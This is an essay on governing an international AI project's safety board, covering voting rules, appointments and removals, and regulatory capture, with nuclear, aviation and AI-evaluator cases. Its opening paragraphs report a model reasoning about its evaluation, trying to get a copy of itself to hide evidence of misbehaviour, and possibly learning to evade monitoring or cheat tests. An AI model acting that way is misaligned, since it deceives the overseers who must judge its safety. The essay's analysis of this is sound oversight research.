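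The model's intentions were even harder to test. METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such obvious misconduct, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

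This makes good test results hard to interpret. In the example of the run with ten times the computing power, suppose the engineers fix the tests and the current model now behaves perfectly. Some of them would conclude that the danger was never real, and others that the model had learned what the tests check for. More tests of the same kind can't show who is right. METR thinks that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. A board inside a joint project could be entitled to that access.

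### Disagreement among experts

Experts also start from very different beliefs about how dangerous AI is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 10 to 20 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9 percent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, puts it at effectively zero. These figures are hard to compare because some people mean extinction, others mean a permanent loss of human control, and many don't give a time frame.

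Long-range forecasts also cover the whole future of AI, while a board would estimate the danger from one training run. Hastings-Woodhouse expects estimates for the project's next stage to be more accurate than these forecasts. People who disagree about the risk from AI over the next century might still agree fairly closely on the risk from the next model.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed the 111 experts whom Hastings-Woodhouse cites. He found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people might not be able to control. Asked to rate the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.3, academics 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. A board's confidence in its power to halt a training run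 could therefore depend on its members' professional backgrounds.

Respondents agreed more than this suggests, since 77 percent thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey is also weak evidence about experts in general. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

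Hastings-Woodhouse prefers specialists in catastrophic risk partly because the survey found that respondents who knew safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Learning these concepts might make people worry, or people who already worry might be more likely to learn them. One of the concepts is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Field writes that only 21 percent had heard of it, but his table implies that at least 37 percent knew a little about it, so the ignorance may be less widespread than he suggests.

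The safety researchers were less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts, so a board drawn only from them would lack knowledge that the other groups have.

When its members disagree, a board must also decide how to combine their estimates. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per run, and the five members give the following invented estimates.

| Member | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
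|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 1 in 50,000 |
| C | 1 in 20,000 |
| D | 1 in 1,000 |
| E | 1 in 20 |

Three members put the risk below the limit, so a simple majority would approve the run. The median, 1 in 20,000, is also below the limit. But the average is about 1 in 98, roughly 100 times the limit, and almost all of it comes from member E. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose averages when it adopted its goals, though it was averaging over uncertainty in technical calculations, not over people with different worldviews. If an AI board did the same, any government that appointed one very pessimistic member could stop nearly every run. If the board used the median, it would ignore that member even if she alone had noticed something important.

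### Five votes and a shared blind spot

Voting avoids the need to average, but it works well only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose five members each judge a model wrongly 20 percent of the time, less than the 30 percent assumed earlier, and their errors are independent. If approval takes three votes, a dangerous model passes 5.8 percent of the time, and the board blocks a safe one equally often. If approval takes four votes, a dangerous model passes only 0.7 percent of the time, but the board blocks 26.3 percent of safe ones.

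Now add a 10 percent chance that all five share a blind spot about a dangerous model, perhaps because it recognised the tests they all relied on. In that case, all five vote to approve it. Otherwise they judge independently as before. Under the four-vote rule, the chance that a dangerous model passes is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.007 ≈ 0.106,

or about 10.6 percent. That is roughly 16 times the risk without the blind spot. Requiring all five votes would barely help, since no voting rule can bring the risk below 10 percent when everyone is fooled at once.

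Choosing members who use different methods can help more. Suppose three members rely on tests of the model's behaviour, while the other two study its internal workings. Each group has an independent 10 percent chance of a blind spot.

| Votes needed | Safe model blocked | Dangerous model passes: no blind spot | One blind spot shared by all five | Separate blind spots for groups of three and two |
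|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 15.2% | 19.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.7% | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

Under the four-vote rule, using two methods almost halves the risk. Under a simple majority it increases the risk, because the three members who rely on behavioural tests can approve a model by themselves, and there are two possible blind spots instead of one. So a project that wants a varied board also needs a voting rule that prevents members who share a method from outvoting everybody else.

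In practice the groups would make some of the same mistakes, because both would study the same model and might get their data from the same engineers. The project could reduce this overlap by choosing members with different training and giving them different evidence. One member might review logs of the model's use inside the project, and another might follow the record of design decisions that Feakins and colleagues want. An aviation safety engineer might notice a badly organised argument that AI researchers had stopped questioning, though she would need their help to understand the model.

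### Governments face the same uncertainty

Member states would face the same difficulties if they decided instead. A council that received METR's three figures would still have to choose between 11.3 and 270 hours, and most ministers would understand the figures much less well than a safety board would. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that even the US government's existing audit bodies have the technical expertise to examine an AI project's risk management. Ministers would have to ask experts, so the experts' errors would affect their decisions too. If all nine governments relied on one briefing and its writers had missed a risk, even a unanimous vote would not protect against it.

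Governments could judge safety better if each had its own technical team. Nine teams using different tests might find dangers that one board's staff would miss. But smaller countries would struggle to recruit enough specialists, and teams that used the same tests would add little protection. A safety board could also commission work from all nine teams, so the benefit of having several teams is a reason to gather evidence from several countries more than a reason to give ministers the vote.

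Supporters of state control have a better argument when experts still disagree after doing all they can. Whether the training run goes ahead then depends on the default outcome, and choosing that default means weighing the risk of a disaster against a delay, which isn't a technical question.

The governments could set the scoring rules when they found the project, along with the baseline for measuring risk and the method for combining estimates. But they couldn't foresee every case, and their guidelines might easily not cover a model that cheated on its tests. The board would then need to choose a scoring rule quickly for the current run and publish its reasons. The council could change the rule afterwards, but only for later runs, so that no government could get a blocked model approved by changing how the board scored it.

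## Whether a board can stay independent of the governments that appoint it

A government that can't change how the board scores a model may still be able to change who sits on the board. In the earlier example, three of the five members favour the run with ten times the computing power, but approval takes four votes, so the board refuses. Replacing one sceptic with a supporter would reverse the result without anyone having to override the board or amend the treaty.

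Governments can also put pressure on a board more quietly, by declining to reappoint a member, cutting the board's budget or staff, or rewriting its mandate. A government will tend to use whichever method is easiest, so strengthening one protection does little good if another is weak. For example, if an override takes seven of the nine governments and a 90-day wait, but any five can dismiss a board member the same day, governments in a hurry would probably dismiss sceptical members instead of seeking an override.

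### Terms and appointments

On paper, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has most of the usual safeguards. Its five commissioners need Senate confirmation and serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year. No more than three may belong to the same party. The commission's founding law lets the president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

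Senate confirmation protects the commission less when the president's party controls the Senate. The limit on members from one party is also fairly weak, since a president can look for a sympathetic member of the other party.

Staggered terms mean that a new president inherits a commission mostly chosen by others, but with one vacancy a year, the president can choose a majority within three years. Ten-year terms, with a vacancy every two years, would extend this to up to six years. An AI board that needs four of its five votes to approve a run is more exposed, because if two members are blocking approval, a government that wants it only has to replace one of them. With five-year terms, one of those two seats would come up within four years, and perhaps in the first.

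A board member who wants another term also has a reason to please whoever grants it. When President Trump dismissed a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, its chair, David Wright, had about two weeks left in his own term. The White House had not said whether it would reappoint him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025).

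The usual remedy is a single long term. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve eight years and can't be reappointed. But many will want another job afterwards, and governments have many to offer. A joint project could bar former board members from government posts for a few years, though this would put off some good candidates.

### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

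The commissioner Trump dismissed was Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whom Trump himself had nominated in 2020. President Biden had made Hanson chair in 2021, and his term was due to run until 2029. No president had dismissed a commissioner since the commission began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

Hanson said that Trump had dismissed him without cause. The White House didn't accuse him of misconduct in its reply. A spokeswoman said that organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", and that the president reserves the right to remove employees within his own executive branch, the Los Angeles Times reported. The commission continued with two Democrats and two Republicans.

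The dismissal worried even people who want more reactors. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, warned that removing commissioners arbitrarily creates regulatory uncertainty and could delay the expansion of nuclear power. A joint AI project might have a similar problem, because its members and customers would have less reason to trust an approval if they knew the host had just dismissed someone who opposed it.

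A year later, *Trump v. Slaughter* made dismissals like Hanson's much easier to defend. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the US Supreme Court that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with officials "with whom he cannot work". The case concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service expects the reasoning to reach other commissions that use executive power, for example by issuing binding rules for private companies or deciding cases against them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues such rules and decides such cases.

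Lawyers mostly read the ruling this way. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies whose members now serve at the president's pleasure. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor also names it in her dissent. The article quotes Ari Peskoe, a Harvard legal expert, who points out that the ruling doesn't explicitly end the protections for members of the federal energy commission. It doesn't explicitly end them for nuclear commissioners either, so a dismissed nuclear commissioner could still sue, but would probably lose.

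The president could now probably dismiss members of the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes at will, which is a serious problem for the board. The Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board wouldn't have. The board's lawyers might argue that it restrains only the government's own project and so uses no power against private parties, but nobody has tested that argument.

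Governments can also sway a board with threats, without dismissing anyone. Jody Freeman, another Harvard legal scholar, told Clark and colleagues that the energy commission resisted Trump's first-term efforts to favour coal, but that she strongly doubts it would do so again.

Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority, as the Congressional Research Service notes. For an AI board, whether the law requires four votes or four fifths of the sitting members matters when members are dismissed as well as when seats are vacant. If the president dismisses the two sceptics on a five-member board, the remaining three can approve the training run immediately under the four-fifths rule. Under the four-vote rule, they have to wait for new members, whom the Senate can refuse to confirm. Requiring a fixed number of votes therefore removes much of the reason to dismiss a sceptic, but it also makes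 it easier for a hostile government to paralyse the project.

### Budget, staff and mandate

Three weeks before he dismissed Hanson, Trump signed an executive order titled *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order shows how much a government can change at a commission without dismissing anyone.

Trump ordered the commission to reorganise and cut staff, although the teams that license new reactors could grow. He also ordered cuts to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert body that asked for numerical safety goals in 1979. The committee would shrink to the minimum the law allows and concentrate on licensing questions that were "truly novel or noteworthy".

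The order also affects the commission's income. The commission charges applicants by the hour to review their designs, and a regulator that collects fees usually depends less on the yearly budget. But Trump told the commission to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and to enforce its deadlines by capping the fees it can recover. If a review were unfinished at the deadline, the commission would presumably have to complete it without further payment from the applicant, though the reactor wouldn't be approved automatically.

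The order also changed the commission's mission to include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and requires the commission to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security. This brings regulation closer to promotion, which the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* is meant to prevent. Congress had already moved in this direction with a 2024 act, cited in the order, that told the commission not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily.

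Giving an AI board a similar instruction would undermine the commitment argument, because a board that had to consider the benefits of going ahead would change its mind along with the government.

Trump also told the commission to reconsider the assumption that harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small. His order describes models based on it as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The National Research Council's 1983 committee wanted written guidelines to settle choices like this in advance, but a government that can rewrite the guidelines can change an expert body's conclusions without disputing its measurements. An AI board could face the same pressure over how it extrapolates from small models to large ones.

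The order has a reasonable argument behind it. According to the order, 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Blocking safe reactors may explain some of this decline, and high construction costs and weak demand for electricity probably explain some of it too.

The commission has acted on the order. According to POWER's trade news page *Executive Order 14300*, the commission announced a major reorganisation in February and issued a 553-page proposal in July to rewrite its licensing rules.

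A treaty would protect an AI board's mandate better than a regulator's mandate is protected from executive orders, because one government couldn't amend the treaty alone. The drafters could also protect the board's budget by setting it with a formula. For example, one percent of CFG's estimated budget for its laboratory would give the board at least €100 million a year. But testing could become much more expensive as models grew, and the governments would then have to decide whether to pay for it.

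### The American AI testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small division of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI models, had far less protection than the nuclear commission. In April 2026, its new director held the post for only days, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The director was Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts of his departure differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, writes that he was still onboarding when the department chose someone else, and a department official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

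The Pentagon had already effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. If the Post's account is right, the case shows a difficulty any AI board would have. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a developer, and a government quarrelling with that developer may not trust them.

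Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of the centre's parent institute then took over as acting director.

By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News notes that some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings.

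Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, complained in August that the centre was refusing to publish findings on the manipulation of content by Chinese AI models. The centre's conduct is weak evidence of how a board with fixed terms and a legal mandate would behave. But its failure to publish matters for the many designs in which experts only advise, since advice that nobody may publish puts little pressure on ministers. A joint project's treaty could let its board publish without asking permission, except for details that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

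### The director whom member states voted out

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks that countries comply with the treaty banning those weapons. Its member states re-elected him unanimously in 2000. Two years later the United States, which paid about 22 percent of the organisation's budget, accused him of mismanagement and campaigned for his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have allowed inspections there while the United States was preparing for war.

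The Americans first sought a vote of no confidence in Bustani from the organisation's smaller executive council, but failed. They succeeded on 22 April 2002 at a special session of all the member states, which dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The abstentions decided the outcome. Removal required two thirds of the states present and voting, and abstentions didn't count as votes. The 48 states that voted for removal were 87 percent of the 55 that voted, but only 49 percent of the 98 that voted or abstained. If removal had required two thirds of all 98, the United States would have needed 66 votes, and states that abstained to avoid offending either side would have protected Bustani.

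In 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, set aside the dismissal. It held that letting member states end such an appointment entirely at their discretion would leave officials vulnerable to political pressure. The tribunal awarded Bustani damages, including €50,000 for moral injury. By then his successor had been in office for about a year.

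Bustani ran an organisation but could not block anything, so governments might put even more pressure on a board that could stop a valuable training run.

### Are several governments safer than one?

One person was able to dismiss Hanson, whereas removing Bustani took a diplomatic campaign and two votes. Appointment by several governments therefore gives a board some protection, though it gives the least when those governments agree. Under the invented figures used earlier for overrides, at least six of the nine governments would almost certainly favour a run after a rival's announcement. If the same six could dismiss board members who opposed the run, the board would have the least power to block it when that power was most needed.

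The host country also has some powers that the other member states lack. If it withdraws a board member's security clearance, she can no longer read the safety case, even though she is still on the board.

How board members are chosen also affects whom they depend on. Here are four ways to choose a five-member board in a project with nine governments.

| Method | Who can fill a seat | Who can keep it empty |
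|---|---|---|
| National quotas | One government | The same government |
| Election by two thirds of governments | Any six governments | Any four governments |
| Election from an academy's list | The academy and the governments together | The academy, or enough governments to block an election |
| Members choose successors by four votes | Any four members, including the one leaving | Any two members |

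National quotas are probably the easiest to agree on, because each government knows when its turn will come. But a member may then depend heavily on the government that nominated her, especially if it can recall her or find her next job. If all five members voted as their governments wished, the board would react to a rival's announcement just as the governments did. On the same invented figures, the chance of at least four votes for a run would rise from 34 percent in an ordinary year to 92 percent after such an announcement.

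Electing board members by a two-thirds vote makes each one answerable to several governments. It favours candidates most governments can tolerate, which should keep out obvious partisans but may also keep out the most outspoken experts. However, if six governments regularly vote together, they can eventually fill all five seats.

Any four governments can also block an election. If a member stays in office until her successor takes over, four governments that like her votes have a reason to keep blocking. A deadline of perhaps 90 days, after which scientific academies would fill the seat, would help prevent this.

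The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board already uses a loose form of academic nomination. How much this method limits a government's choice depends heavily on how many names the academy lists. A government given 30 names can look for the most permissive candidate, and the academy has done little more than check qualifications. The academy largely decides who serves if it lists only two or three names for each seat, but governments then have more reason to put pressure on it, and it may depend on them for money.

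Letting board members choose their successors, as the trustees of some AI companies do, gives governments the least influence. But members tend to choose people who think as they do, so a shared blind spot could last for decades. If an appointment to a five-member board needed only three votes, three members could eventually fill every seat with their allies. Requiring four votes would give the minority a say but would cause more deadlocks.

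The best arrangement is probably to split appointments between academies and governments. Academies from several member countries could propose three candidates for each seat, two thirds of the governments could elect one for a single ten-year term, and the academies could choose if the governments failed to. Each board member would then owe her seat to several institutions, none of which could offer her another term. This would work less well if the governments had already pressured the academies, or if they could easily dismiss board members.

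### A board that nobody can remove

Making dismissal impossible would create a different danger. Under the four-vote rule, two members who refused to approve anything could stop the project for ten years. A member might also take bribes from a developer, spy for a rival state or become too ill to work. Governments with no lawful way to deal with such members might abolish the board or leave the treaty, so a board would probably last longer if there were some way to remove its members.

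In *Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court added an argument about blame. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If five experts vote in secret and a catastrophe follows, nobody outside the board can tell who made the mistake. Publishing each member's vote and reasons would meet part of this objection, but it would also let an angry government see whom to punish. A council of nine governments is no better by Hamilton's standard, because it spreads the blame even more widely.

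Supporters of an independent board can reply that members should be removable only for a stated cause that a court has examined. The case of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, shows how this can work. Trump dismissed her in August 2025, saying he had cause. The Supreme Court upheld the governors' protection and found that the administration hadn't let her argue her case, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026).

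The Court also left in place an order that prevents Trump from removing Cook until the litigation ends. Without the order, Roberts wrote, protection from dismissal would become "little more than at-will employment", according to Ballotpedia. He added that whether Trump can ultimately remove her depends partly on the facts. A board due to vote on a training run next month needs the kind of protection Cook has, which keeps members in their seats while a case is heard. Money awarded afterwards, which Bustani received when he won his case, would be little use to it.

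The treaty would have to define cause for removal narrowly. Bribery, leaking secrets and long absence are fairly easy to include, and the drafters could state that a member's votes are never grounds for removal. A member who votes against every training run is a harder case, because her opponents would call this neglect of duty. A court could check whether she had studied the safety case and given reasons that responded to it, without judging whether her conclusion was right.

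Even narrow grounds for removal leave room for pretexts. A government could investigate only the sceptics on the board, thoroughly enough to find a genuine but minor offence. A court that considered only whether the charge was true would miss this. The treaty could guard against it by allowing removal only for serious offences, and only when several of the academies, rather than a government, bring the charge.

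The choice of court is difficult too. The host country's courts could most easily enforce a judgment against the people running the project, but other member states might not trust those courts. An international tribunal would be more neutral but might be slower. Bustani waited almost 15 months for his ruling, and a joint project could train several models in that time. A deadline of perhaps 60 days would help, with the board member staying in office until the tribunal ruled.

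If a member were accused of spying, the host would want to cut off their access immediately. This would be fairly safe if approval still took four votes, because suspending a sceptic would have the same effect as that member voting no. But a government that wanted to stop the run could falsely accuse a supporter, which might delay the project by 60 days.

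## Whether a board can stay independent of the developers it oversees

A board might come to judge risks the way the project's engineers do, even if no government could dismiss its members. In the earlier example, two of the five members are blocking the training run that would use ten times the computing power. If a year of working with the engineers persuades one of the two that the worrying results come from badly designed tests, the run goes ahead. She may be right, or she may have been persuaded because she heard the engineers' explanation much more often than the opposing one.

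### How capture works without bribes

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually secure the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A favourable rule may be worth millions to a firm while costing each member of the public a few cents, so the firm has far more reason to lobby for it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not let a new airline onto the main ones since its creation in 1938.

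Stigler had private firms in mind. A joint AI project would have no ordinary shareholders, and the governments that owned it would also have set up the board. But the project's managers would want to build the next model, its engineers would have spent years preparing for it, and together they would control most of what the board needed to do its job.

Relying on the developers for information is probably the biggest threat to the board's independence. The board would read a safety case that the engineers wrote, about tests they designed, on a model that only they could run. The engineers could mislead the board without lying, because somebody has to choose which of several thousand test results go into the summary, and engineers who believe the model is safe will tend to leave out results they consider flukes.

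The board would also need staff who understood the evidence. AI companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out, and a joint project would hire many of the people who have it. An examiner who hopes to work for the project later has some reason to stay on good terms with its managers. If the project also paid for the board's tests or lent it computing power, the board would rely on the project's goodwill to keep testing.

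Finally, people tend to adopt the views of those they admire and see every day. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" in Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). His subject was bank regulators in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, but an examiner at an AI project could lose her independence the same way, even if she never thought about her next job, because she would spend her days with some of the most respected researchers in her field.

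### How to tell capture from honest agreement

Carpenter and Moss think critics allege capture too easily. They define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A critic therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry wanted the change and plausibly caused it.

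Suppose an AI safety board approves 38 of 40 training runs over ten years. The developers might have captured the board, or their engineers might be careful and apply only when a run is safe. It's hard to tell which without knowing how many runs the board should have approved, and experts disagree widely about that.

A joint project could make it easier to tell whether the board is still independent. If the governments had agreed in advance on a limit on risk and a method of estimating it, outsiders could see whether the board later abandoned the method at the engineers' request. The board could also send some safety cases to reviewers who had never met the engineers. If the reviewers regularly found more risk than the board did, the developers might have captured the board, or the board might know more about the model.

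A better test would use a case with a known answer. Suppose the engineers discovered a serious flaw in a model a year after the board approved it. Someone could give the original safety case to outside reviewers who hadn't heard about the flaw. If they found the flaw quickly, and the board's larger staff had missed it, the board's superior knowledge could not explain its approval.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only makes regulation less useful. A weakly captured safety board might still stop the most reckless training runs. But it could do more harm than good if governments took its approval as a reason to stop asking their own questions.

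### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' employees to check their own companies' aircraft. At Boeing, these employees belong to a unit that the company manages under FAA supervision. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

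The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

The first version of MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees per activation. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, but several FAA officials who needed to know didn't learn of the change. A panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete system. The FAA had received information about parts of the system but had not put it together.

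*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the US House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about this, and none of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure at work.

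Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had also deceived the FAA about how widely MCAS could operate. The deceived FAA group decides what training airlines must provide. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, but a jury acquitted him. Pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS, which contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

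Not all of this fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. An agency can be deceived while sincerely trying to protect the public, and 45 people can miss things because they are busy. The strongest evidence of capture is probably a dispute about a different part of the aircraft. FAA specialists wanted more protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, and the committee found that FAA managers overruled them after Boeing objected. In that case the agency had the information and its experts had reached a conclusion.

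### Who grounded the aircraft first

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came five months after the first, on 10 March 2019.

China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and Indonesia's soon followed. The FAA told other countries that day that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. On 12 March, regulators in Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union and elsewhere grounded it. Canada did so on the morning of 13 March. The FAA, the regulator with the closest relationship to Boeing, grounded it a few hours later, after all the other major regulators.

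The FAA's own analysts had forecast further crashes, so it could have required less evidence before acting after the second one. Its defenders could say that it was waiting for evidence, since it cited satellite tracking and material from the crash site that linked the two accidents. Canada gave similar reasons. China may have acted quickly partly because it was in a trade dispute with the United States.

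The foreign regulators hadn't protected anyone in 2017, when most of them relied largely on the FAA's work to accept the 737 MAX. They became useful in 2019 because they could all see that two nearly new aircraft had crashed, and each could ground the 737 MAX without asking the FAA. They also decided separately when to let it fly again. The FAA allowed it back in November 2020, the European regulator did so two months later after its own review, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023.

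The acceptance of the aircraft in 2017 may be the more relevant precedent for a joint AI project. Nine national AI institutes that read the same summary from the project would probably approve the same dangerous run. A crash is also much easier to observe from abroad than a model that behaves badly inside a closed datacentre.

Congress reformed the delegation system in December 2020 without ending it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, and requires the agency to approve the company employees who act on its behalf. It also allows fines for supervisors who interfere with them. But in February 2024, a month after a fuselage panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, an expert group created by the act reported that Boeing's structure still allowed retaliation against these employees, for example through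 their pay.

The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. It renewed the company's delegated authority for three years in May 2025. In September it let Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, alternating weeks with the FAA. This seems a sensible compromise, since the agency can compare its own findings with the company's. An AI board that had to delegate some of its testing could repeat a random sample of those tests itself.

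### Japan's regulator before and after Fukushima

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, and some retired to senior jobs in power companies. The agency also knew much less about the reactors than the companies did.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, more than twice the height the plant was designed to withstand. TEPCO gave Japan's nuclear safety agency this figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

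Japan's parliament set up an independent commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. In July 2012 the commission blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", and described the regulators as captives of the industry. For example, in the early 1990s a government safety commission had asked the power companies to write the explanation of why reactor designs didn't need to allow for a long loss of electrical power, which later destroyed the Fukushima reactors.

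This case fits Carpenter and Moss's test fairly well. The public interest was clear enough in hindsight, the rules moved away from it, and the companies worked to keep them lenient. The case also shows how much the overseer of a joint AI project could concede by letting the developer draft the overseer's reasons.

In September 2012, parliament replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints the authority's five commissioners with parliament's consent. The authority sits under the environment ministry but makes its decisions independently. The law bars its staff, with some early exceptions, from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Most of its first staff came from the bodies it replaced, because few other people in Japan had the necessary training.

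In November 2024, the new authority formally refused a reactor for the first time under the rules it adopted after Fukushima. By then it had approved 17 reactors. The rules prohibit important reactor buildings above faults that may still be active. The Japan Atomic Power Company had applied in 2015 to restart unit 2 of its Tsuruga plant, and in 2020 the authority found that the company had rewritten some of its geological data. After a long interruption in the review and further surveys, the authority refused permission because the company had not ruled out an active fault under the reactor.

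It helped the authority that refusal was the default outcome. The rules required the company to show that the fault wasn't active, so the authority didn't need to prove that it was. The work also continued through a change of personnel. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whose fault reviews had angered the industry, left when his term ended in 2014. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, took over, and his review led to the refusal.

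But Tsuruga was a relatively easy case to refuse. The reactor had been idle since 2011, so a refusal only kept it idle, and the company had damaged its own credibility. When the government wanted reactors to run beyond 60 years, the authority approved new rules in February 2023 by four votes to one. Ishiwatari voted against, and one of the four in favour complained that an outside deadline had rushed them.

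It also took a disaster for Japan to create the new authority in 2012. A joint AI project would need a board like that from the start, because a catastrophe with an AI system might not leave a chance to create one afterward.

### Evaluators who want to be let back in

Several outside organisations already examine developers' frontier AI models, and they have some of the same problems that a safety board's staff would have. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard the same thing from evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed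 to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), she asks what they avoid saying in order to keep their access.

METR has tried harder than most to stay independent of AI developers. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Independence makes hiring difficult. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that it must compete directly with the laboratories for staff.

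METR has been unusually open about how its relationships with companies affected its work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR discloses that it offered a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without publicity. Its staff objected to redactions only when they had a fairly strong reason. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and they tried not to invite comparisons between companies. They still stand by their conclusions.

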